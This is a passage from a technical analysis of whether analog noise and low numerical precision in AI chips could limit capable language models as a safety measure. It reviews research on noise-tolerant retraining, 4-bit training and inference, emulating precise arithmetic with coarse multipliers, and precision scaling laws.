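Analog chips add conversion error, read noise, drift and programming noise, which is the fixed error that remains after a circuit writes a weight. Büchel and colleagues based their noise model on measurements of a 64-core phase-change chip on which programming noise dominates. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* gives a formula for that chip's noise, under which a weight half as large as the largest in its column has a typical error of about 10% of its own value, and a weight a tenth as large as the largest has an error of about 30%. Small weights have larger relative errors because part of the noise is the same size for every weight. The results are still usable because each output adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and many of the errors cancel.

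Conversion error depends on the range a converter covers. An 8-bit converter for values from -10 to 10 rounds to steps of about 0.08. If one output reaches 40, the designer can widen the range to -40 to 40, which makes the steps four times as coarse for every output, or keep the range and record the 40 as 10. Software on an ordinary chip can choose a new range for every token. Doing this in analog hardware takes a lot of resources, so designers usually fix the ranges in advance.

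### Retraining a model to tolerate noise

Büchel and colleagues, who work mostly at IBM, adapted two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (about 1.2 billion). They used distillation, in which each model generated 20 billion tokens of text and a copy of it trained on that text. During training, software rounded inputs and outputs to 8 bits and added random errors to the copy's weights, typically 2 to 3% of the largest weight feeding the same output.

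The software also clipped the largest weights after every training step. Clipping helped more than the added noise, and the two together worked best. Suppose the largest weight in a column is 0.90 and another is 0.07. By the formula above, the smaller weight has a typical error of 35%. If clipping cuts the largest weight to 0.35, the chip can spread a narrower range of weights across its full range of conductances, and the error on 0.07 falls to about 19%. Training adjusts the other weights to make up for the clipped one.

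The adaptation used less than 1% as many tokens as the models' original training. For Phi-3-mini, it took about 230 hours on 96 NVIDIA V100s, chips that date from 2017. Büchel and colleagues acknowledge that this is too expensive for many researchers, but it is cheap for a company that trains large models.

The table shows average scores, in percent, on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, and separate scores for one of them, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

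| Version | Phi-3-mini, average | Phi-3-mini, maths | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no noise | 70.0 | 79.9 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Original, with noise | 62.0 | 58.5 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| Adapted, with noise | 66.2 | 71.4 | 40.9 | 30.8 |
| Trained for 4-bit weights, no noise | 65.7 | 69.9 | 40.2 | 27.0 |
| Trained for 4-bit weights, with noise | 60.6 | 60.1 | 37.9 | 20.9 |
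| Rounded to 4 bits after training, no noise | 67.6 | 74.8 | 42.4 | 37.4 |
| Rounded to 4 bits after training, with noise | 43.7 | 17.0 | 33.0 | 14.8 |

Noise lowered the original Phi-3-mini's average score by 8 points, and adaptation reduced that loss to 3.8. For Llama, adaptation reduced the loss from 9.8 points to 4.6. The benefit of adaptation is larger than these figures show, because the adapted models also ran with 8-bit converters, while the noisy originals did not. With noise, the adapted models did about as well as noise-free models trained for 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs.

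The maths scores fell much further than the averages, perhaps because mistakes build up over several steps. If a problem takes five steps and each can fail independently, raising the failure rate per step from 4.4% to 10.2% cuts the success rate from 80% to 58%. Adaptation also restored scores unevenly. Phi-3-mini's score on a medical exam fell from 52.9% to 44.9%, and adaptation raised it only to 46.4%.

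Preparing a model for low precision does not reliably prepare it for noise. SpinQuant, a method that rounds the weights after training, made Phi-3-mini far more sensitive to noise, as the last row shows. Training with rounded weights helped somewhat. Noise then lowered Phi-3-mini's score by 5.1 points instead of 8, although the score was lower to begin with. Büchel and colleagues explain that a model trained this way learns to work around one predictable set of rounding errors. If a weight of 0.74 always becomes 0.60, the other weights can compensate, but programming noise gives every chip a different set of errors.

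Extra computation at answer time also helped. Büchel and colleagues had the models answer each of 500 competition maths problems many times, then used a second model's scores to help select the best answer. As the number of answers grew, the gap between the noisy adapted model and the noise-free original narrowed by 0.4 points for Phi-3-mini and 3.6 for Llama. The same programming errors affect every answer from one chip, so voting can't average them away. But language models generate text partly at random, so a model that is right only some of the time can still produce a good answer for the second model to select.

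### Correcting errors without retraining

Büchel and colleagues called for a less resource-intensive method that would work after training. Karfakis and Gupta (2026) developed one in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*. It rearranges the numbers so that the chip's errors affect the results less, without changing what the network computes.

The main step is a rotation, which mixes values in a way that a digital circuit can later undo. For example, it can turn 8, 0, 0 and 0 into four values of size 4. This halves the largest value, so the chip can cover a narrower range with finer steps. On perfect hardware, undoing the rotation would give exactly the original result.

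The method also removes the constant part of each input. If an input always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, the analog circuit only has to handle the difference from 5. The contribution of the 5 never changes, so a digital circuit can add it at the end.

Karfakis and Gupta tested language models of 1 to 14 billion weights in simulation. With ordinary arithmetic, the largest model, Microsoft's Phi-4, averaged 74.4% on four multiple-choice tests. Its average fell to 27.0% on simulated resistive memory with 6-bit output converters, one day after programming. Guessing on four-option questions would give 25%. With the rotations, the average rose to 72.2%. The method adds less than 1% to the number of operations.

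Fixed rotations, which need no training, restored nearly all of Phi-4's measured ability on this hardware. Someone who had tested only the unmodified model could have concluded that the hardware made it harmless. Smaller models recovered less. In a direct comparison on Llama-3.2-1B under noise, the unmodified model scored 36.4%, the rotated model scored 42.8%, and Büchel and colleagues' retrained version scored 45.5%.

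### Protecting the most sensitive parts

Another approach is to do the most error-prone work digitally. It suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few for each token. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing* used simulation to test two such models, OLMoE with 7 billion weights and DeepSeekMoE with 16 billion.

Some parts of these models, such as attention (which lets each token draw on earlier ones), process every token. In OLMoE, the attention layers hold only 3.9% of the weights, yet running just those layers on analog hardware harmed the model more than running experts that hold 81.5% of the weights. Rahman and Qian (2026), in *Attention Under Attack*, likewise found that the layers that prepare attention's inputs were the most sensitive to analog noise in the language models they studied.

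The researchers proved for a simplified model that experts handling common tokens develop larger weights, which have larger programming errors. They therefore kept the experts containing the largest weights digital, along with the always-active parts. The table gives OLMoE's average score on eight tests at the chip's measured noise and at multiples of it. The energy figures are estimates.

| Share of weights kept digital | Measured noise | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | Tokens per joule |
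|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no analog noise) | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 11 |
| 0% | 61.1% | 58.5% | 49.7% | 23,949 |
| 5.4% | 62.0% | 60.7% | 56.7% | 124 |
| 17.0% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 58.6% | 62 |
| 28.7% | 62.5% | 61.8% | 59.6% | 36 |

At 2.5 times the measured noise, keeping 28.7% of the weights digital recovers almost three-quarters of the lost accuracy. This uses up most of the energy savings, but the mixed system is still more than three times as energy-efficient as a fully digital one. In this case, the network can keep most of its ability despite the noise, but it needs more energy to do so.

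The key-value cache is harder to protect because the chip must write new values to it with every token. Most designs keep it digital. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated storing it on analog devices for nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Noise raised average perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better) from 11.06 to 33.91, and the smallest models were affected most.

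The damage came mainly from errors in the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Attention divides a fixed total weight among the earlier tokens, and when none is especially relevant, models tend to put the excess on the first. An error there affects every later step. When Feng and colleagues kept the first 8 tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory, about 1.6% of an 8,000-token text, average perplexity fell to 11.95.

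In a simulation of Qwen3-8B on a chip at 100°C, the unprotected model solved 42.7% of the GSM8K problems. Averaging, which resembles von Neumann's use of redundant parts, raised this to 61.4% and used 30% more energy. Protecting the sensitive tokens raised it to 80.2% and used 3% more energy. A regulator who considered only averaging would have put the extra energy needed to overcome the noise about ten times too high.

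### Training on analog devices

All of the methods so far prepare a model elsewhere and then run it on the analog chip. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, simulated further training on the chip itself. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, their version trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

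The simulated devices could hold only about 100 distinct values, so most training adjustments were too small to store. A digital memory therefore added up the adjustments for each weight until they amounted to a full step. Li and colleagues also kept a few unusually large inputs from setting the converter range for all the others. On question-answering tests that give partial credit, Llama-3-8B scored 46.8% with perfect converters, 24.5% with noisy 7-bit ones and 43.6% once the large inputs were handled separately. Without the digital memory, the score fell to 28.7%.

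These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulation sent the largest inputs for the trained correction through a path without converter errors. Only the attention weights in 6 of Llama-3-8B's 32 blocks and their corrections were analog. Every other design also used digital circuits for part of the work, as the table shows.

| Approach | Weights in the models tested | What had analog errors | What stayed digital |
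|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with noise | 1.2 and 3.8 billion | Layers with fixed weights | Attention calculation, key-value cache |
| Rotation | 1 to 14 billion | Most layers with fixed weights | Attention calculation, first and last layers, undoing the rotations |
| Mixture of experts | 7 and 16 billion | Most experts | Attention, output layer, experts that process every token, the most sensitive other experts |
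| Analog key-value cache | 0.6 to 32 billion | Most of the cache and the layers that fill it | First and most recent tokens |
| Low-rank adaptation | 1.2 to 8 billion | Attention weights in some or all blocks, and the trained corrections | Other layers, adding up small adjustments |

A rule that required noisy chips would therefore achieve little if operators could put ordinary digital circuits beside them.

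### Stronger noise

Preparation helps most when the noise is strong. When Büchel and colleagues doubled the measured programming noise, their adapted Phi-3-mini scored 20.6 points higher than the version trained for 4-bit weights. But noise can still harm a prepared network. In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2027) trained a small image classifier at four simulated noise levels and tested it at the same levels. The classifier had 100 categories, so guessing would be right 1% of the time.

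| Noise level | Unprepared | Trained with noise | Also trained to preserve attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86.3% | 85.0% | 87.2% |
| 0.10 | 64.3% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 0.15 | 10.1% | 71.5% | 77.0% |
| 0.20 | 2.1% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

The last column is for a network that was also trained to pay attention to the same parts of the picture as a noise-free copy. The unprepared network's performance collapsed between noise levels of 0.10 and 0.15, while that of the prepared networks declined gradually. Strong noise can therefore reduce the performance of a network of fixed size even after careful training. The experiment does not establish whether a larger network could make up the difference, as von Neumann's theory would suggest.

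### Neuromorphic chips

Results from digital neuromorphic chips provide little evidence about noise. Intel's Loihi 2 computes with whole numbers and stores each weight in 8 bits, so running language models on it tests the effects of low precision and an unusual chip design. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a model with 370 million weights for this chip. Most of the model's weights take one of three values (one positive, one negative and zero), so the chip can mostly add instead of multiplying.

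In a simulation on an ordinary graphics processor, the model averaged 39.6% on six language tests both before and after rounding to 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations. With 8-bit activations, the score fell to 38.5%. Abreu and colleagues ran one block of the model on a Loihi 2 chip, and its outputs closely matched the simulation's. They estimate that the full model would generate 41.5 tokens a second, almost three times as fast as similar-sized models on a small NVIDIA computer.

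The model is weak by current standards. A conventional model with 500 million weights scored 51.1% on the same tests, but Abreu and colleagues expect better training could close much of that gap. Nothing in the results suggests that the chip limits the model's ability, though a model with 370 million weights is too small to reveal much about large models.

Other researchers convert existing language models into spiking ones. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) represent each activation as a short train of spikes. The value 3 becomes three spikes followed by five silent steps, and negative values use negative spikes. The chip can then add up the weights for whichever inputs spiked. Meta's LLaMA2-7B averaged 70.4% on six tests before conversion and 66.4% afterwards, with weights rounded to 4 bits. LLaMA2-13B fell from about 73.2% to 70.5%. The 73.2% figure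 is the average of the six scores listed in the paper, which reports the average as 80.69%, apparently by mistake.

In the same comparison, both spiking models outperformed the 4-bit versions that used ordinary multiplication. The losses come from coarse rounding and would be the same on every run. Xu and colleagues estimated the energy savings and did not measure them on a neuromorphic chip.

Mixed-signal systems are a better test of noise because their artificial neurons are analog circuits that differ from one another. In *Neuromorphic Hardware in the Loop*, Sebastian Schmitt and colleagues (2017) used the BrainScaleS system in Heidelberg to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They first trained the network in software and transferred it to the hardware, where it was less accurate. Then they ran examples on the hardware, recorded how its neurons behaved and used software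 to calculate how to change the weights. After a few dozen rounds, the network was almost as accurate as the software version.

This method, called training with the chip in the loop, does not require an accurate description of every faulty circuit. Schmitt and colleagues found that the weight changes only had to be roughly right. So a hardware fault need not permanently limit a network if the owner can observe the chip and keep training the network. But the tasks in the study were far simpler than what language models do.

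### Tests that are still missing

None of these experiments ran a model as large as today's leading ones on analog hardware. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 200 times as many weights as Phi-4. Tests of large networks on real analog chips are rare. According to Büchel and colleagues, earlier work that confirmed hardware-aware training on recent chips used networks with fewer than 50 million weights. Karfakis and Gupta cite a 2025 demonstration of ALBERT, a small language model, on a real analog chip. Patel and Singh judge that neuromorphic computing is not yet ready for production use with the largest models.

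Limited evidence suggests that larger models tolerate noise better. The rotations worked best on the largest models, and noise in the key-value cache did the most harm to the smallest. If this trend holds at larger scales, noise would restrict leading models less than the models in these experiments.

The experiments also did not test dangerous capabilities. They used exam questions, school maths and ordinary text. Büchel and colleagues checked whether models still refused harmful requests, but not whether the models could carry them out. Finding a software vulnerability can take hundreds of steps, so an error rate that lowers scores on short questions by a few points might ruin a long attempt. But an agent can also run its code, detect a failure and try again. Researchers would have to run agents on noisy hardware to find out which effect is stronger.

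None of these researchers made a real chip noisier on purpose. They were trying to make analog hardware useful, and they raised the noise only in simulation to see how well their methods still worked. A proper test of noise as a safety limit would fix the amount of noise and the number of devices, forbid digital helper circuits, and give a skilled team time and computing power to restore the model's abilities. Testing only an unprepared model would greatly overstate the protection, since Phi-4, for example, recovered from 27.0% to 72.2%.

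## How far numerical precision can be cut before ability falls

Developers can prepare a model for digital rounding more easily than for analog noise because rounding errors are predictable, and they have a strong commercial reason to do so. As a result, there is much more evidence on low precision than on noise, including tests of models with hundreds of billions of weights on real chips. Training a model takes more precision than running one, which takes surprisingly little. This difference is the best argument for using precision as a safety limit.

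### Running a model at 8 and 4 bits

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models in three formats for *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*. Two formats use 8 bits for both weights and activations, one with floating-point numbers and the other with whole numbers. The third rounds the weights to 4 bits and leaves the activations at 16. The table gives some of the scores. The exam questions come from six hard tests on which guessing would score zero, and the long-text test uses inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

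| Weights in model | Test | 16-bit | 8-bit floating point | 8-bit whole numbers | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Exam questions | 27.6 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| 8 billion | Writing code | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| 8 billion | Long texts | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| 70 billion | Exam questions | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| 70 billion | Writing code | 79.7 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
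| 70 billion | Long texts | 83.3 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.2 |
| 405 billion | Exam questions | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |
| 405 billion | Writing code | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 85.1 |

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the 70-billion-weight model wrote slightly better code at 4 bits than at 16. Rounding the largest model's weights to 4 bits also let it run on 4 chips instead of 16, which cut the cost of each query by a factor of five to seven. A rule that only limited precision would push operators towards a format that many already prefer.

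Short tests might miss errors that build up over a long task. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions on agent tasks. One model fixed 52.2% of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified in either format. On BrowseComp, which requires long web searches, it scored 39.5% in both, using about 140,000 tokens per attempt. In 4-bit, its score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 24.4% to 22.1%, but its score on a test of office work rose from 17.2% to 19.1%. If rounding errors built up steadily, the 4-bit version should have scored lower on BrowseComp.

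Some developers now use 4-bit weights from a model's first open-weight release. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights in a 4-bit format. Moonshot AI trained its November 2025 model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to work with 4-bit weights in its experts, and reported its benchmark scores at that precision. Other parts of these models stay at 16 bits.

Lower precision also frees memory. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose 16-bit weights fill most of the memory of four NVIDIA B300 chips, leaving room for a key-value cache of only 213,000 tokens across all users. The 4-bit version leaves room for 8.2 million tokens.

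### Where losses appear first

Ability falls first in small models, on hard problems and on long inputs. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models that write long chains of thought. The table gives average scores on five tests of maths, science and programming for four sizes of one model family, using the best rounding method in each case. In the last column, the weights, activations and key-value cache all use 4 bits.

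| Weights in model | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 4 bits throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 47.4% | 38.1% | 38.4% |
| 7 billion | 63.3% | 63.9% | 58.8% | 52.9% |
| 14 billion | 71.9% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| 32 billion | 74.5% | 73.7% | 71.3% | 72.2% |

With 4 bits throughout, the largest model lost 4.2 points on competition maths, 1.4 on a mixed set of easy and hard problems, and none on school maths. The larger losses on harder problems are somewhat encouraging for a safety limit, because many dangerous tasks are hard. But the larger models, which are the most likely to be dangerous, lost the least.

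The rounding method can matter more than the number of bits. When Liu and colleagues stored the 7-billion-weight model's key-value cache in 4 bits, one method gave an average score of 61.6% and another gave 6.3%. The second method failed because a few values in the cache were far larger than the rest. As with analog noise, testing only one method could make the precision limit look much stronger than it is.

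Some of the apparent loss of ability at low precision is a failure to stop reasoning after reaching the right answer. In the Meta study *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 3 bits. Its score on 500 maths problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and its average chain of thought grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400. In 139 of its 265 failures, the model had reached the right answer partway through and then abandoned it.

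The two versions differed most at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning, and hardly at all at mathematical symbols. Lotfi and colleagues therefore lowered the probability of 50 such words. This required no training, prevented up to 58% of these errors and improved accuracy by as much as 14.2%. If the 3-bit model had stopped whenever it reached a right answer, it would have scored about 75%. No method could do this perfectly, because the model has no sure way to identify which of its answers are right.

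Results on long inputs conflict. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) found average losses below 1% at 8 bits and between 1.8% and 6.9% at 4 bits, depending on the method. Losses were larger for finding facts in texts of 128,000 tokens and for languages other than English. In the worst case, a 70-billion-weight Llama model lost 59% on a multilingual search test, but a Qwen model of nearly the same size gained 0.6% with the same method.

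Kurtić and colleagues had found almost no loss on long texts, but they averaged over inputs as short as 4,000 tokens and tuned their rounding with sample data. The worst losses that Mekala and colleagues found came from a simpler method that popular software uses by default. An operator who knows about the problem can choose another method or keep the model at 8 bits, so these losses would mostly affect careless users.

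### Training a model in 4 bits

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes how NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens, using its 4-bit format for most of the multiplications. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the model scored 62.58%, against 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. The 4-bit model was slightly better at maths (86.9% against 86.2%) and worse at coding (56.7% against 59.5%).

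Engineers also compare training runs by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The 4-bit run's loss was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit run's for most of training and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. Four techniques kept the gap this small, and removing any one of them made the results worse.

NVIDIA kept the first two and last eight blocks of the network in BF16, a higher-precision format than FP4. These blocks hold 16% of the network's linear layers (the ones that multiply by weights). The last layers need a wider range of values and finer steps than FP4 offers.

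Unusually large values can make the rounding too coarse for the rest of their block. A random Hadamard transform deals with this by spreading each large value over all 16 numbers in the block, like the rotations that let Phi-4 run on simulated analog hardware. It first flips some signs at random so that a regular pattern in the data cannot line up with the mixing and persist. NVIDIA used the transform only when calculating how to change the weights.

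Two-dimensional scaling gives each square of 16 by 16 weights a single scale, so each weight rounds to the same value in both directions. The network reads its table of weights along the rows when it makes a prediction and along the columns when it sends the error backward, so scaling row and column blocks separately can round the same weight differently. For example, a weight of 0.74 that shares a row block with a weight of 0.90 but is the largest in its column block would round to 0.60 on the way forward and stay at 0.74 on the way back. The algorithm would then be correcting a slightly different network from the one that made the error.

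Stochastic rounding preserves small values on average. The two FP4 values nearest to 0.1 are 0 and 0.5, and ordinary rounding always turns 0.1 into 0. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. NVIDIA needed stochastic rounding for the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. Applying it to the weights or activations made a smaller model's training fail, because it increases the error of each number.

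### What still needs high precision

The best evidence for a precision limit comes from the same experiments. When NVIDIA put every linear layer in 4 bits, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling. The run kept the master weights, the accumulated gradients and the optimizer's running averages of past adjustments in 32 bits. Attention and several other parts used 16 or 32 bits.

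Larger runs have confirmed that this mixture works. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable training in NVFP4 on up to 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model that has 550 billion weights, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA again left roughly the last 15% of the network in higher precision. To estimate how much 4-bit arithmetic raised the loss, engineers copied the model at three points during training and continued each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the copies, although three short continuations can't show what a full 16-bit run would have achieved.

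The Ultra run also diverged after about 8 trillion tokens. To save time, engineers had started adding up gradients for the output layer in BF16 instead of FP32. Part of the training signal had a weight of only 0.05, which made its contributions small enough for BF16 to round away. Returning to FP32 fixed the problem. A second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens, persisted in BF16, so 4-bit arithmetic probably did not cause it.

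*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case that some precision is necessary. It compares training recipes and combines the best parts of several. One important change was a way to make gradients right on average with less error than stochastic rounding. With the last 15% of layers in BF16, an 8-billion-weight model trained on 1 trillion tokens using the combined recipe finished with a loss less than 1.2% above that of a 16-bit run. The gap was less than 0.81% for a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion weights.

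When Agrusa and colleagues put all the layers of the 8-billion-weight model in 4 bits, even this recipe diverged after 300 billion tokens. A close variant had worked without any high-precision layers, but only on small models over short runs. They also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. A precision limit might therefore stop large training runs while allowing small ones, as a safety rule needs to, but a short test would not reliably show whether the limit worked.

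Other researchers have since reduced how much high precision training needs:

| Training run | Weights | Tokens in 4-bit training | What stayed more precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 2025 run | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 16% of linear layers, attention, 32-bit master weights |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 20 trillion | Last 15% of the network, attention projections and several other parts |
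| Dory1.0-4B | 4 billion | 4.5 trillion | 32-bit master weights and optimizer; no exemption for the first or last layers |
| Full-Stack FP4 | 3 billion | 64 billion | 16-bit master weights, a small correction to each table of weights, parts of attention |

In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a network that rescales its values after every layer, which may have helped by keeping them in a narrow range. They then trained the model on about 1.5 trillion more tokens in BF16. In *Full-Stack FP4*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) stored even the optimizer's running averages in 4 bits and kept no 32-bit copy of the weights. Their loss was 0.84% above that of a 16-bit run. However, they simulated the 4-bit arithmetic and trained on only 64 billion tokens, about a fifth of the number at which the 8-billion-weight model had failed. These runs cast doubt on whether any particular layer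 needs high precision, but all of them still used some high precision.

### Building precise arithmetic out of coarse arithmetic

If training needs some precise arithmetic, a regulator might require chips that have none. The difficulty is that software can assemble a precise product from several imprecise ones, a technique called emulation. Suppose a calculator can multiply only two-digit numbers and someone wants 1234 × 5678. They can split 1234 into 12 hundreds and 34, and 5678 into 56 hundreds and 78, then multiply each piece by each piece:

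| Product of the pieces | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 56 = 672 | 10,000 | 6,720,000 |
| 12 × 78 = 936 | 100 | 93,600 |
| 34 × 56 = 1,904 | 100 | 190,400 |
| 34 × 78 = 2,652 | 1 | 2,652 |
| Total | | 7,006,652 |

The total is exactly 1234 × 5678. Four small multiplications and some additions have replaced one large multiplication, and nothing is lost.

The same method works on chips. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits (23 stored and an implied leading 1), and a BF16 number has 8. Three BF16 numbers can therefore hold the digits of one FP32 number, and multiplying two FP32 numbers takes 3 × 3 = 9 BF16 products. In 2019, Greg Henry, Peter Tang and Alexander Heinecke of Intel projected that splitting numbers this way could be up to 5.2 times as fast as ordinary FP32 arithmetic.

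Nine BF16 products can be faster than one FP32 product because AI chips have far more low-precision circuits. NVIDIA's published peak rates for a B200 are about 2,250 trillion operations a second in BF16 and about 80 trillion in FP32. Using nine BF16 operations for each FP32 operation would therefore give about 250 trillion a second, about three times the native FP32 rate. Removing the FP32 multipliers from such a chip would hardly slow large matrix multiplications.

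The Ozaki scheme extends this to whole tables of numbers. It cuts each number into slices narrow enough that the chip can add thousands of slice products without rounding. For example, 7-bit slices give 14-bit products, and adding 4,096 of them takes at most 26 bits, which fits in a 32-bit total. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so it needs eight slices, and multiplying each slice of one number by each slice of another takes 64 multiplications. Leaving out the products too small to affect the result reduces this to 36.

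In 2023, Hiroyuki Ootomo, Ozaki and Rio Yokota ran the scheme on the 8-bit whole-number circuits of NVIDIA chips. On consumer models, which have few 64-bit circuits, it was faster than NVIDIA's own 64-bit software. It also sped up a simulation of quantum circuits by up to 4.33 times at the same accuracy.

### Would a 4-bit chip block training?

Hardware with only 4-bit multipliers can also emulate BF16 multiplication. Doubled FP4 values include every whole number from -4 to 4, which gives nine possible digits. Three such digits in base nine can represent every whole number up to 364. For example, 200 is 2 × 81 + 4 × 9 + 2. The 8 significant bits of a BF16 number go up to 255, so three FP4 digits are enough, and a BF16 product takes nine FP4 products.

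NVIDIA's GB200 performs four FP4 multiplications in the time of one in BF16. In the 12-billion-weight run, 84% of the linear layers used FP4 and 16% used BF16, so if an FP4 product takes 1 unit of time, the average product took 0.84 + 0.16 × 4 = 1.48 units. Emulating each BF16 product with nine FP4 multiplications would raise the average to 0.84 + 0.16 × 9 = 2.28 units, or 54% more. Blocks containing numbers of very different sizes would need extra digits. With four digits, each emulated product would take 16 multiplications, and the linear layers would take 2.3 times as long as in the original run. Emulating attention and rearranging the data would add to this, so the true cost could be several times higher, but a well-funded developer could probably afford it.

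Emulating the 32-bit master weights takes even less computation, because the algorithm adjusts them so rarely. NVIDIA's run processed about 6 million tokens between adjustments. Each weight takes part in three multiplications per token (one forward and two backward), or about 18 million per adjustment. If emulating each adjustment took a thousand operations, it would add less than 0.01% to the computation.

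A stricter rule could also restrict addition, since NVIDIA's 4-bit circuits currently add up their products in FP32. But a processor that can add short whole numbers exactly can also add long ones by carrying digits, as people do on paper, or the additions could be done on an ordinary processor next to it. To prevent this, a designer would have to remove exact arithmetic entirely, and then the chip could not run normal software. Analog chips come closer to lacking exact arithmetic, because random errors in their partial results would carry into the total.

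Requiring low-precision arithmetic would therefore make training more expensive but would not prevent it. A developer who has to do two or three times as many multiplications can use more chips or wait longer, so the rule would work much like a modest cap on computing power.

### One or two bits per weight

A weight with no bits stores nothing, but a developer who can add weights can work around any precision limit above zero bits. Suppose four 1-bit weights are worth plus or minus 8, 4, 2 and 1. Together they can represent any odd number from -15 to 15, which gives 16 evenly spaced values, as many as a 4-bit weight has. The value 5, for example, is 8 - 4 + 2 - 1. If all four multiply the same input, they can replace one 4-bit weight without changing what the network computes. A limit on precision therefore constrains the network only when something else restricts the number of weights.

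Networks trained with very coarse weights can do better than this fourfold exchange. In 2024, Shuming Ma and colleagues at Microsoft trained language models whose weights could be only -1, 0 or 1, which takes about 1.58 bits each. At 700 million weights, the model's perplexity (lower is better) was 12.87, against 12.33 for a 16-bit model of the same size. At 3 billion weights, the disadvantage had disappeared, with a perplexity of 9.91 against 10.04. The models were small and trained briefly, and their training still used more precise copies of the weights.

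Rounding an existing model this coarsely works less well, as the 3-bit results above suggest. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer compared formats from 3 to 8 bits in more than 35,000 experiments on models of up to 176 billion weights. For a fixed amount of storage, 4 bits per weight was almost always best. Going down to 3 bits made room for more weights, but with the methods they tested, the extra weights did not make up for the lost precision. Still, 3 bits can be better than 16 for the same storage. Liu and colleagues found that a 32-billion-weight model at 3 bits scored about 17% higher on programming than a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits, although both took up about 14.5 GB.

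Precision scaling laws describe this exchange mathematically. In 2024, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues fitted one to more than 465 training runs. They proposed that training with coarse weights has the same effect as having fewer of them. If a model has N weights of P bits, its effective number of weights is

N × (1 − e^(−P/γ)),

where γ is a constant that measures how sensitive the model is to precision. The table uses γ = 2.5 for illustration and compares each format with 16 bits.

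| Bits per weight | Effective share of the weights | Weights needed to match a 16-bit model | Storage compared with the 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | 1.04 times as many | 52% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.25 times as many | 31% |
| 2 | 55% | 1.8 times as many | 23% |
| 1 | 33% | 3.0 times as many | 19% |

By this formula, a developer limited to 2 bits could make up the loss with 1.8 times as many weights and still use less than a quarter of the storage. The estimate is uncertain for leading models because Kumar and colleagues checked their predictions only on models of up to 1.7 billion weights.

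Their results also partly support precision limits, because models trained on more data lose more when their weights are rounded after training. Leading models learn from enormous amounts of data, so they could be unusually sensitive to rounding. So far the effect seems manageable at 4 bits, since the Llama 3.1 models lost little at that precision even though Meta trained them on about 15 trillion tokens.

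More training data can also compensate for lower precision. Agrusa and colleagues describe an earlier scaling law from a 4-bit training method called Quartet. It links rounding errors in the forward pass to how efficiently a model uses its weights, and biased gradients to how efficiently it uses data. NVIDIA found that an 8-billion-weight model trained in MXFP4, a 4-bit format with larger blocks and coarser scales than NVFP4, needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as with NVFP4.

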